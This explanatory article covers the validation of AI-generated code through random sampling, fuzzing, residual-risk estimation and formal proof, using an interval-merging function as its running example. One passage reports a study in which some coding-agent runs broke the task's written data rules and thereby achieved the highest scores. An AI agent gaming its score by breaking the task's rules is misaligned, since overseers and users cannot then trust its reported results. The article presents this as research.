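# Validating AI-Generated Code: Monte Carlo Sampling and Formal Proof

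## What it means to validate a generated program

Validating a program means gathering enough evidence that it does its job to justify using it. Software engineers mainly do this by running the program on a selection of inputs and checking the results, or by proving mathematically that it meets a written statement of what it must do. Both methods are much older than AI models that write code, and neither depends on who or what wrote the program. With these models, someone can get a function in seconds and ask again for a different one, but then has to accept or reject code that no colleague wrote or can explain.

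### From a request to a program

A language model writes a program one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the request and the text so far, and the surrounding software randomly picks one according to those probabilities. This repeats until the program is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely one.

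Even at temperature 0, a model usually does not give the same program every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this to how servers group requests. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are nearly tied, the rounding can decide which one is chosen, and all the text that follows builds on that choice. The company's engineers gave an open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After the engineers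 rewrote the arithmetic routines so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 responses were identical.

Variation grows when the model works as a coding agent, reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on a benchmark of 500 real software issues, repeating every configuration ten times. Runs of the same agent on the same issue often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and ended in different solutions. One agent solved 34.4% of the issues on an average attempt. Given five attempts at each issue, it solved 52.9% at least once, but only 15.5% all five times.

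Newer models can be steadier on average. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of web development tasks, the standard deviation of the overall grade across three repeats was 0.004 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and about 0.025 for its Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, though three repeats give only a rough figure. But individual programs can still vary a lot when the average over many tasks is steady. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) reported that code generated from the same instruction differed in structure, correctness and test results. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), a comparison of AI and human C++ code, still assumes that one prompt can yield structurally different programs.

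We can therefore treat the model or agent as a random source of programs. In *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) formalize this with a *generator*, which is a probability distribution over programs for each task description. Each request draws one program from that distribution. This definition requires no knowledge of the model's internals.

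### A small function and its specification

Suppose a booking system needs a function, `merge`, that takes a list of time intervals within one day and joins those that overlap. Given 9:00–10:30, 10:00–11:00 and 14:00–15:00, it should return 9:00–11:00 and 14:00–15:00.

That description sounds complete, but it leaves open what happens to 9:00–10:00 and 10:00–11:00, which touch without overlapping. Two programs drawn for the request could reasonably disagree. A *specification* is a statement of what the program must do, and a formal specification is one written in logic that a machine can check. For `merge`, let times be whole minutes from 0 to 1,440, and let an interval (s, e), with 0 ≤ s < e ≤ 1,440, cover the minutes from s up to but not including e. The input is any finite list of such intervals. The output must be a list of such intervals too, and must meet two conditions:

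- The output covers a minute exactly when some input interval covers it.
- The output intervals stand in order of time, and each ends strictly before the next begins.

The second condition forces touching intervals to merge, and between them the two conditions leave exactly one right output for every input.

The usual method is to sort the intervals by starting time and go through them, keeping track of a current interval. If the next interval starts no later than the current one ends, the program extends the current one to the later of the two ends. Otherwise, it outputs the current interval and makes the next one current. This is easy to get slightly wrong, and two faulty versions will be useful here. The version with the *nesting bug* always uses the end of the next interval, even when that end is earlier, so 9:00–12:00 followed by 10:00–11:00 becomes 9:00–11:00, which loses an hour. The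 version with the *all-day bug* computes lengths modulo 1,440, a habit from code that handles bookings past midnight, and discards intervals of length zero. A booking from midnight to midnight has length 1,440, which becomes 0, so the program discards it.

A *test* is a run of the program on one input, with a verdict on the result. The *oracle* is whatever gives that verdict. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a function that accepts or rejects observed behaviour, though it may not give an answer for every case. It calls an oracle sound if everything the oracle accepts is correct. `merge` has a sound oracle that is slow but hard to get wrong. It marks the minutes covered by the input on one row of 1,440 boxes and those covered by the output on another, compares the rows, and checks the output's order and gaps. An oracle that detects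 only crashes would be unsound, because it would accept both faulty versions.

Real tasks seldom have such a convenient check. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, then scored the delivered programs on flights the agents had never seen. Ten of 312 runs broke the task's written rules about data, and the seven highest scores all came from those ten. Anyone using the score as the only oracle would have picked a program that violated its specification.

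*Exhaustive testing* means running the program on every possible input and checking each output against the oracle. There are 1,037,520 possible intervals in a day. At a million tests a second, testing all lists of one interval takes about a second, all lists of two takes twelve days, and all lists of three takes about 35,000 years. The specification doesn't limit the list's length, so the set of possible inputs is infinite.

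In *Monte Carlo sampling*, the tester runs the program on a random sample of inputs rather than all of them. The tester draws the sample from an *input distribution*, a description of how often each input occurs in use, and uses the share of wrong results to estimate how often the program fails.

*Formal verification* is a machine-checked proof that the program meets its formal specification on every input the specification allows. For `merge`, the core of the proof is a statement that stays true throughout the loop: after the program has handled the first k intervals, the intervals already written out and the current one together form the correct merge of those k. Proving this means showing that it holds after the first interval and that each further step preserves it. For the version with the nesting bug, the second part fails because the statement becomes false when the next interval ends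 before the current one. The proof attempt therefore exposes the bug even if nobody thought to test 9:00–12:00 with 10:00–11:00.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

"This code is 90% reliable" could mean that nine in ten programs from this generator are correct. It could also mean that this particular program gives the right result nine times in ten. Write Π for a program drawn from the generator, π for one fixed program, f for the correct function, and X for an input drawn from the input distribution. Then

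- *generator error* = P(Π and f differ on at least one input);
- *failure probability* of π = P(π(X) ≠ f(X)).

Generator error is measured over random draws of the program, while failure probability is measured over random inputs to a fixed program. Valentin and colleagues call generator error "functional error". They also define "pointwise error", P(Π(X) ≠ f(X)), in which both the program and the input vary. It equals the average failure probability of the generator's programs.

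These measures can differ widely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that out of every 100 programs drawn for `merge`, 90 are correct, six have the nesting bug and four have the all-day bug, so generator error is 10%. Let the inputs be lists of two intervals, with every interval equally likely. A program with the nesting bug fails on about a third of the lists, because two random intervals are about equally likely to be separate, overlap partly, or have one inside the other. A program with the all-day bug fails on about one list in 519,000. The pointwise error is about 2%, although no individual program fails on 2% of the lists.

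Benchmark scores measure generators. The most common score, pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt solves a task, averaged over the benchmark's tasks. To the extent that the benchmark's tests catch the errors, it equals one minus the average generator error. A high score is a good reason for optimism before anyone has looked at the code, but it doesn't show whether a particular program is one of the bad ones. To measure how much results can vary between identical runs, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six agent-model pairings 52 times each on their flight-delay task. For the median pairing, the standard deviation between runs was 0.0107 on their accuracy scale, while the averages of all six pairings lay within 0.0095 of one another. For a team running an agent once, chance therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of pairing.

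A million clean runs of one version of `merge` are strong evidence about that version but very weak evidence about the next program the generator will produce. If an agent rewrites the function to add a feature, somebody has to test the new version because it is a new sample from the generator.

### Incorrect programs that almost never fail

A program is incorrect if it gives a wrong output on even one admissible input, but its failure probability depends on the inputs as much as on the code. The version of `merge` with the all-day bug is incorrect because the specification admits a booking from midnight to midnight, but it would pass all 1,000 tests on the random two-interval lists above about 99.8% of the time. The bug would never appear at a dental practice that closes every evening, but it would appear constantly at a village hall that people hire by the day. Similarly, the nesting bug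 gives wrong output for a third of random pairs, but its failure probability is zero in the calendar of a single room that can't be double-booked, because no interval there lies inside another.

A bug of this sort remained for years in TimSort, a heavily used sorting method that Tim Peters devised for Python and that Java later adopted. TimSort finds stretches of the data that are already in order, keeps a stack of their lengths, and merges them step by step. The code reserves a fixed amount of space for the stack, on the assumption that each length exceeds the sum of the next two. After each merge, the program checked this rule only near the top of the stack. For example, merging 25 and 20 turns lengths of 120, 80, 25, 20 and 30 into 120, 80, 45 and 30. The check passes, but the rule is broken further down the stack because 120 is less than 80 plus 45. With enough such violations, the stack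 outgrows its space and the program crashes.

Researchers found the error while trying to prove the Java version correct. Extensive testing had missed it, which is unsurprising because the smallest input they found that crashed the Java code was an array of about 67 million elements with a very particular structure. Peters (2015) confirmed on Python's bug tracker that the flaw affected every current version of the language. He wanted it fixed but marked it low priority, because no machine had enough memory to hold an array that would trigger it. A day later he added that the Java developers had changed this part of the method in a way that made the crash possible on current hardware. The same logical error therefore had a failure probability of exactly zero in Python and a tiny positive one in Java. Even the tiny probability deserved attention, because it assumes normal use, and an attacker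 who knows how to build the array can cause the crash on purpose.

### What tests cannot show and algorithms cannot decide

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". He drew this conclusion from a hardware example. His university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would therefore perform almost none of them in its lifetime. Dijkstra argued that people still demand that it get every one right because they do not know in advance which few they will need.

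Taken literally, Dijkstra's remark is too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has finitely many inputs, testing all of them proves it correct, and that Dijkstra's own example depends on how long this takes. For instance, a test can show within a second that `merge` is right on every list of one interval. For larger input sets, the remark holds as a claim about correctness. Dijkstra also considered "testing by sampling" and found it unsatisfactory, because whole classes of critical cases might go untested. This is a fair objection to using a sample to prove correctness, but a weaker one to using it to estimate failure probability, because rare cases contribute little to that probability. However, the estimate requires knowing how often each case arises, and Dijkstra demanded perfection because we generally don't know this.

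His remedy was to reason about the program's structure instead of treating it as a closed box. This reasoning cannot be fully automated, because no algorithm can determine, for every generated program, whether it always agrees with a reference program known to be right. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. If a property concerns only a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide for all programs which ones have it.

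No checker can take any program and determine, infallibly and in finite time, whether it behaves exactly like a correct `merge`. Suppose one could. For any program A and input i, let T be a program that runs A on i, ignores the result, and then merges its own list correctly. T behaves exactly like `merge` if A stops on i, and never returns anything if A runs forever. The checker's verdict on T would therefore reveal whether A stops on i, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program and input.

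The theorem rules out a single method that succeeds on every program, but particular programs can still be proved correct. The loop argument above outlines such a proof for `merge`. Finding a proof may take ingenuity and may fail, but checking a finished proof is mechanical and always ends. A cautious buyer can therefore accept only generated code that comes with a proof, though this policy will reject some correct programs. Another option is to restrict the programming language so that the hard cases cannot arise. Because correctness on all inputs is undecidable in general, Valentin and colleagues instead ask how likely a program is to be right on a typical input, which sampling can estimate.

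If a version of `merge` passes every test, that shows that it works on the inputs tried. If those inputs came from a realistic distribution, the result also supports an upper limit on the probability of failure, and the limit gets lower as the number of tests grows. The all-day bug could still be present. A proof would rule out that bug and every other departure from the specification, for lists of any length, including lists chosen by an attacker. But a proof only shows that the program meets its specification. If the second condition had required touching intervals to stay separate, a program that kept them separate could have been proved correct even if the calendar's users wanted them merged.

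## Choosing test inputs when the space cannot be covered

A function that takes two 64-bit integers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At a billion tests a second, testing them all would take about 10²² years. The space of programs is larger still. A model that writes 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can produce 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts.

Generator error is measured over possible texts, while the failure probability of one program is measured only over that program's inputs. Most possible texts are gibberish that the generator would almost never produce, and many of the rest are the same program with different variable names. The number of random samples needed to estimate a failure probability doesn't depend on the size of the space, but the result depends heavily on the distribution they are drawn from.

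Exhaustive testing is still possible when the input space is small. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision* (Gladman, Innocente and colleagues, 2025) compares functions such as sine and logarithm across 13 mathematical libraries. A single-precision number occupies 32 bits, so a function of one such number has about 4.3 billion inputs. The team tested them all and could report the largest error exactly. A function of two such numbers has up to 2⁶⁴ inputs, which would take 585 years to test at a billion a second, and a function of one double-precision number has almost as many. For these functions, the team used a guided search that splits the range in half, tries about a million random values in each half, and continues where the errors are largest. The search can miss larger errors, so the paper reports the errors it finds only as lower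 bounds on the worst error.

Even an exhaustive run covers only the conditions the testers held fixed. In AMD's library, the hyperbolic tangent is correctly rounded for every single-precision input under the usual rounding mode. But with the processor set to round towards zero, it returns 1 for an input near 9, where the right answer is the largest single-precision number below 1. The rounding mode is also an input, although it isn't one of the function's arguments.

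### Where the inputs come from

The most direct way to find out how often a program will fail in use is to test it on inputs from actual use. A booking company could take last year's lists of bookings, draw 10,000 at random and run the new `merge` on them. The input distribution is then last year's use, so the result supports a claim about failure probability only for customers who behave as last year's did. If those customers were dental practices, the recordings would contain no all-day bookings, and the tests would miss any failures that such bookings might cause when the company signed up village halls. Recordings may also leave out requests that the old program rejected, and there are no recordings for a function that does something new.

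Without recordings, a tester can make all inputs equally likely, but must still decide which inputs are possible. No uniform distribution exists over lists of unlimited length, for instance, so the tester must choose how long the lists can be. Uniform inputs can also look nothing like real ones. Only about one in 1,080 random pairs of intervals touch exactly, with one ending as the other starts, while a dentist with back-to-back appointments has touching intervals all day. The chance of uniformly drawing an unsigned 64-bit integer below a million is about 5 in 100 trillion, although most numbers that people type are that small. A failure rate from uniform tests therefore estimates how often the program fails on uniform inputs. It can help compare two versions of a program, and it describes real use when the real inputs are close to uniform, as encryption keys are.

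In *property-based testing*, the tester writes a recipe for random inputs and a property that every result must have. For `merge`, the property could be the two conditions in its specification. QuickCheck, a tool first written for Haskell and now available in many other languages, draws inputs from the recipe and checks the property on each. When an input fails, QuickCheck looks for a smaller one that also fails, which makes the fault easier to understand.

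The recipe's author chooses the distribution, and usually favours short lists and boundary values. Suppose one interval in twenty runs from midnight to midnight. A hundred lists of two intervals would then almost certainly find the all-day bug (the probability of missing it is about 35 in a million), while a hundred uniform lists would find it with a probability of about 1 in 5,000. The program fails on about 10% of the recipe's lists, but this rate doesn't reflect real calendars. A recipe that favours inputs likely to cause failures is good for finding faults, but the tester can't use it to measure how often users will meet them without knowing how much it over-represents each case and correcting for that. If every list passes, the tester can claim a low failure probability on inputs from that recipe.

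*Fuzzing* starts with working inputs, called seeds, and changes them at random by flipping bits or by deleting and copying pieces. This suits programs that read complicated formats. Random bytes almost never form a valid image file, so an image reader would reject them before reaching most of its code, while a slightly damaged photograph can get much further. The distribution of test inputs depends on the seeds and on the kinds of change the fuzzer makes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) points out that statistical claims from a fuzzing campaign hold only over the inputs the fuzzer can generate. Fuzzing also usually relies on an oracle that detects crashes and memory errors, in which case a campaign without failures supports a claim only about those errors.

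Dijkstra objected to sampling because it might leave whole classes of critical cases untested. *Partitioning* addresses this by dividing the inputs into classes and testing some from each. For two bookings, the classes might be separate, touching, partly overlapping and nested. One test per class doesn't represent any distribution of inputs. It supports a claim about the whole class only if the program treats every member alike, which the specification can't guarantee. For example, the pair 9:00–12:00 and 10:00–11:00 seems to represent nested bookings well, and it exposes the nesting bug. But it misses the all-day bug, which only appears with pairs like a midnight-to-midnight booking and 10:00–11:00, even though these are also nested.

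Reading the code can sometimes justify the assumption. If a version of `merge` only compares and copies times, its behaviour depends only on their order. Three intervals have six endpoints, so six clock times are enough to represent every possible order. Six times allow 15 intervals and 15³ = 3,375 lists of three. Testing these takes a few milliseconds and shows whether the code is correct for all lists of three intervals, while testing every such list by brute force would take 35,000 years. The smaller test set is enough only if the assumption holds. The version with the all-day bug does arithmetic on the times, for example, and would pass every test if the six times all lay between 9:00 and 17:00.

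Partitioning can also help estimate how often the code will fail in use if the tester knows how common each class is. Suppose one pair of bookings in a hundred has one booking strictly inside the other. The version with the nesting bug fails on all of these pairs and no others, so its failure probability is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0, or 1%. A random sample of 100 pairs from use would miss the bug 37% of the time. A tester who tries even one pair from each class will find it and can then calculate the failure probability from the class's share.

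### Estimating the chance of something new

Suppose a fuzzer has run for a day without a failure, and the tester wants to know whether to continue. Ecologists have a similar problem when they collect insects in a rainforest and want to know how likely the next catch is to be a new species. Böhme applied their methods to testing. Each input is a catch, and its species is the behaviour it triggers, such as its path through the code together with whether the program crashed. The *residual risk* is the chance that the next input reveals a bug not yet found. Böhme's method addresses this risk indirectly by estimating the *discovery probability*, the chance that the next input reveals any behaviour not yet seen.

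The usual formula for the discovery probability is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If n inputs have produced f₁ behaviours that each occurred exactly once, the estimated chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is f₁/n. For example, if a million inputs have produced 50 such behaviours, the estimate is 50/1,000,000, or 1 in 20,000, so the tester can expect to run about 20,000 more inputs before seeing a new behaviour.

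The formula counts behaviours that occurred once because an input would have shown something new if drawn last only if no other input in the sample shared its behaviour. The sample has 50 such inputs in a million. Since the draws are independent and come from the same distribution, any of the million could equally well have come last. The chance that the last draw showed something new was therefore about 50 in a million, and the chance for the next draw is almost the same.

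A behaviour with probability p is absent from n draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected total probability of the unseen behaviours is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ over all behaviours. The expected value of the estimate, f₁/n, is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Each term in this second sum is the matching term in the first divided by 1 − p, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. It can be calculated without knowing the number of possible inputs or behaviours.

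*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) shows that the Good–Turing estimate, f₁/n, is the first term of a longer series that also uses the number of behaviours that occurred twice, three times and so on. The full series removes nearly all of the bias, but its value varies too much from sample to sample to be useful. Lee and Böhme therefore searched for formulas with a smaller expected squared error, using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters candidate formulas and keeps the best. When there were at least as many samples as classes, the formulas it found beat Good–Turing in over 96% of runs. Their squared error was about 80% of Good–Turing's, so the typical error fell by only about a tenth.

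Böhme's main example is a week-long campaign on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads JPEG images, with the fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop (AFL). After 12 hours, AFL had run 63.6 million inputs without a crash, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The estimated chance of a new path was 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 such paths remained, and the estimate was 0.8 in a million. A tester judging by the time since the last new path would have drawn the opposite conclusion, because that time fell from 18 minutes at the first check to 31 seconds at the second.

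If a failure would count as a new behaviour and no failure has occurred yet, the residual risk can't exceed the discovery probability. This is why *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the estimate as an upper bound on the probability of generating an input that exposes an error. Böhme overstates this result in arguing that testing can show that bugs are absent with likelihood 1 − U, where U is the chance of a new behaviour. The quantity 1 − U is only the chance that the next input shows nothing new. A program that fails on one input in a trillion still contains a bug, however close 1 − U is to one.

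The bound also depends on the oracle. In the version of `merge` with the nesting bug, nested and partly overlapping bookings take the same path through the code. If the oracle detects only crashes, the wrong results look like behaviour the tester has already seen. The estimate could then fall almost to zero even if a third of the outputs were wrong.

The same ratio can describe what users encounter if the draws come from users. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies it to beta testing, in which volunteers try software before release. Each report is a draw and each distinct defect is a class, so the ratio weights defects by how many people run into them. Ten defects behind an obscure menu may matter less than one on the sign-in screen. The data must record every encounter, because a bug tracker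 that merges duplicate reports would list each defect once and the ratio would be 1.

Their "upper bound" can fall below the true value. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects, the average estimate after 50 reports was 8.1%, against a true value of 7.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 57% of the samples. A team that needs a bound for its own release should therefore add a margin. Every draw in the simulation was an encounter with a defect, so to get a probability per user, the team must also count users who had no trouble. The estimate applies only to the software in its current state. If developers fix a defect that blocks people at sign-in, those people will then use code that none of them had reached before.

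### Dependent code and adaptive fuzzers

Testers often count individual pieces of code instead of whole paths. A single input can then run hundreds of pieces for the first time and make the estimate jump. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2026) describe an imaginary program in which four pieces of code have run exactly once after 99 runs. The hundredth run enters a long, unexplored branch and raises that count to 1,021. The Good–Turing estimate goes from 0.04 to 10.21, which can't be a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one piece that has run exactly once, which gives two in 99 before the jump and three in 100 after it.

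They also measured the difference on real software. After 24 hours of fuzzing the font library FreeType in one campaign, 425 pieces of code had run exactly once, but all of them were in just 59 runs. When the fuzzer generated the same number of inputs again, 58 reached new code, almost exactly what the smaller count implied. Across eight programs, the new method's median error was a fifth of Good–Turing's. The improvement matters most to testers waiting for the risk to fall below a threshold. For the database SQLite, the true chance of reaching new code fell to one in a thousand after about six minutes. The new estimate reached that level after seven minutes and Good–Turing's after almost six hours.

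The chance of reaching new code is still a poor guide to the chance of failure, because most new code works. On four programs with known bugs, the new estimate overstated the true chance of finding a bug by a factor of 38 to 348. Good–Turing was worse by a factor of three to twenty. Either estimate can therefore serve as a cautious upper bound on the chance of finding a bug, but a high value is weak evidence that the program has bugs.

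All of this assumes a fixed input distribution, but AFL and many other modern fuzzers are adaptive. They record which code each input reaches and add any input that reaches new code to the seeds. Suppose a program crashes on files that begin with four particular bytes, and it checks those bytes one at a time. Four random bytes have a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching. An adaptive fuzzer that gets the first byte right reaches new code, saves the file and continues from there. If it changes only the byte that matters at each stage, it needs about 256 attempts per byte, or roughly 1,000 in all.

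This makes adaptive fuzzers good at finding bugs, but it also makes the estimate less reliable. In the example, the chance that the next input causes the crash rises from 1 in 4.3 billion to 1 in 256 as the seeds improve, while Good–Turing still divides by all the earlier inputs. Böhme reported in 2018 that the estimates still worked reasonably well on AFL. However, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) concluded that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing substantially understate the risk. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches the permitted level might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to fall that low.

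They proposed two corrections, and Lee and Böhme later tested both on the same eight programs. One counts only the rare behaviours that have appeared since the fuzzer last added a seed. Its estimates were too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program. The other keeps a separate record for each seed and averages the results, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each seed. Its estimates were typically about 70 times too high, or about 30 times too high when combined with the new way of counting. A tester who needs a usable estimate can let an adaptive fuzzer search for bugs first, then freeze its seeds and estimate from a fresh, non-adaptive run.

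### Rare triggers and attackers

Some faults are so rare that no realistic amount of random testing will find them. A function that returns the absolute value of a signed 64-bit integer can have such a fault. These integers run from −2⁶³ to 2⁶³ − 1, so the lowest one has no positive counterpart. In many languages, the obvious code returns it unchanged and still negative. A trillion uniform draws would include it with a probability of 10¹²/2⁶⁴, or about 5 in 100 million. A 50% chance would take about 400 years at a billion draws a second. Counting rare paths doesn't help either, because the faulty input follows the same path as every other negative number.

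An experienced tester would find this fault quickly, because any sensible recipe or partition includes the lowest and highest integers. A fault that appears only for one customer number is harder to find, since nothing marks that number as special. An adaptive fuzzer can't work towards it byte by byte if the program compares the whole number at once, because a partly correct guess reaches no new code. Some fuzzers get round this by copying constants from the program's comparisons and trying them as inputs. That fails if the program stores only a hash of the number, because the original is hard to recover from the hash.

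The guided search by Gladman and colleagues has a similar limitation. It looks for regions where the errors in a sample are large, so it can easily miss one bad input surrounded by good ones. One function they examined in the GNU C library, which computes (1 + x)ⁿ, has such an input. It returns "not a number" instead of infinity for a certain tiny x when n is 5,263,617,841,566,842,879, a value that a tester would be unlikely to choose.

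In ordinary use, a fault this rare may not matter. If every input is equally likely, nobody is likely to see a failure with a probability of 1 in 2⁶⁴. But that probability weights each bad input by how often it occurs in the input distribution, and an attacker chooses inputs to cause a failure instead of drawing from that distribution. Anyone who discovers the all-day bug can trigger it every time by booking from midnight to midnight, even in a system where such bookings would otherwise appear in one list in 519,000. The risk from an attacker therefore depends on whether there is any bad input they can submit and how much work it takes to find.

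Cheap computing makes the search easier. Böhme's example of a guarantee a client might ask for is a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ per input. He also reports that Google's OSS-Fuzz service was generating about ten trillion test inputs a day for more than 50 projects. An attacker with that capacity would trigger a failure of that probability about 100,000 times a day.

The discovery probability can still give some idea of the effort needed to find a new path or a crash. After 24 hours of the libjpeg-turbo campaign, each input had a chance of 8 in ten million of finding a new path. The expected wait was therefore about 1.3 million inputs, and a crash would take at least as long. This estimate would hold for an attacker who continued with the same fuzzer and seeds, if AFL's adaptation didn't bias it. It doesn't apply to someone who reads the source code or uses a different tool.

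Testers can also use statistics to extrapolate from typical results to extreme ones. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) covers fuzzers that look for differences in behaviour between similar inputs. These differences can leak secrets, for example when a password check takes longer on a nearly correct guess. The largest difference found so far may not be the largest possible. Extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to predict record floods, can estimate the risk that further fuzzing will find a larger one. This estimate applies only to further runs of the same random process, and an attacker may construct an input that the process would practically never produce.

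A claim that holds against attackers must cover every input the program accepts. Exhaustive testing can establish such a claim when the input space is small, and developers can sometimes make it small by making the program reject inputs nobody needs. Otherwise, someone has to prove the code correct or reason about it, as in the argument that reduced all lists of three intervals to 3,375 tests.

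## How many samples a claim needs

The number of random tests needed to bound a program's failure probability depends on the bound and the confidence level. At 95% confidence, about 300 tests with no failures rule out a failure probability of 1% or more, while ruling out one in a billion or more takes about 3 billion. A claim about a code generator also requires testing many of its programs, because running more inputs on each program can't make up for testing too few programs.

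### When every test passes

If a program fails a random test with probability p, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, the chance of passing 299 tests is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. So if a tester requires 299 passes in a row, a program with a failure probability of at least 1% has less than a 5% chance of being accepted.

The *confidence level* is how often such a procedure gives a limit that holds, over repeated use. To claim with confidence C that the failure probability is below p, the tester needs enough tests to make (1 − p)ⁿ at most 1 − C. Taking logarithms gives

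n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up to a whole number. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so 95% confidence takes about 3/p tests. Conversely, n passes support a limit of about 3/n. Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" when none of the n patients in a trial has an adverse reaction, and Böhme (2019), in *MCPA*, applies it to software.

| Failure probability to rule out | Passing tests needed (95% confidence) | Time at 1,000 tests a second |
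|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 0.3 seconds |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 3 seconds |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 30 seconds |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 5 minutes |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2,995,731 | 50 minutes |
| 10⁻⁷ | about 30 million | 8 hours |
| 10⁻⁸ | about 300 million | 3.5 days |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 3 billion | 35 days |

Going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the number of tests needed only from 3/p to 4.6/p, while making the failure-rate limit p ten times lower takes ten times as many tests.

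The formula does not include the number of possible inputs, because each draw has probability p of landing on a failing input whether there are a thousand inputs or 2¹²⁸. For example, there are about 1.08 trillion lists of two intervals, and the version of `merge` with the all-day bug fails on about one in 519,000 of them. Testing about 1.6 million random lists would expose the bug with 95% probability, although that is only one in every 700,000 possible lists.

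Methods that count inputs exactly don't have this advantage. Böhme compared random sampling with probabilistic symbolic execution, which turns each path through the code into a logical formula and counts the inputs that satisfy it. On a small program that took values from 0 to 9, the exact method took 57 seconds. Sampling ran the program 3.8 million times in half a second, and its estimates were usually within 0.0005 of the exact probabilities. Sampling was just as fast for much larger ranges, where the exact method became impractical.

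The formula assumes that the tests are independent draws from the distribution of inputs in actual use. If a tester makes 3,000 inputs by slightly changing 30 recorded ones, they may give little more evidence than 30 independent tests. Programs that remember earlier inputs cause a similar problem, because a failure can depend on those inputs. The tester can then treat a whole user session, from login to logout, as a single test. If the test distribution differs from actual use, but no input is more than r times as common in use as in the tests, the failure probability in use is at most r times the one in testing. With r = 10, an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 becomes 1 in 100.

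The oracle must also be reliable, and the program must stay the same. If the oracle detects only half of all failures, the true limit is twice the calculated one. A developer who changes the program must start the count again from zero.

### When some tests fail

A program can fail a test and still meet its limit on failure probability, but the tester then needs a larger sample to show this. If p is the probability that the program fails a test, the chance of at most one failure in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. This chance falls to 5% after about 4.7/p tests, and the chance of at most two failures falls to 5% after about 6.3/p. To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 tests with no failures, 4,700 with one or 6,300 with two.

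Before starting, the tester has to decide how many failures to allow. Suppose someone plans 2,995 tests, sees one failure and extends the run to 4,742, which would have been enough if the plan had allowed one failure from the start. A program that fails once in 1,000 inputs now has two chances to pass, and it does so about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Estimating a failure probability p takes more tests than putting a limit on it. The share of failures observed in n tests has a standard error, or typical distance from p, of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of p, so getting within 20% of p that often requires 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.2p, which gives n ≈ 96/p. The tester should expect about 96 failures in that many tests, which is 32 times as many tests as the zero-failure rule requires.

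If an absolute margin is enough, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that works for every p. The chance that the estimate is off by ε or more is at most 2exp(−2nε²), so a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence requires ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or 18,445 tests. Halving the margin quadruples the number of tests, so the inequality is of little help with rare failures. Estimating a probability to within one in a million would take 1.8 trillion tests, while 3 million tests with no failures are enough to show that it is below one in a million.

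A *Clopper–Pearson interval* usually requires fewer tests than Hoeffding's inequality because it uses the observed number of failures. It contains the values of p for which that number would be neither surprisingly high nor surprisingly low. Böhme stopped testing once this interval was narrow enough. For a margin of 0.001 at 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires 2.6 million tests, while Böhme's procedure stopped after an average of 4,809 when the true probability was 1 in 10,000.

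The more familiar interval, which extends 1.96 estimated standard errors either side of the observed share, is unreliable when failures are rare. If p is one in 100 million, there is a 37% chance that 100 million tests will produce no failures. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval contains only zero and misses the true value. In Böhme's simulations of this case, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true value less than 80% of the time.

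### Checking whether a patch worked

Some crashes occur only occasionally, and engineers can't reproduce them on demand. After fixing one, they have to decide how long the program must run without a crash before concluding that the fix worked. Böhme takes this question from a team at Facebook and answers it with the zero-failure rule.

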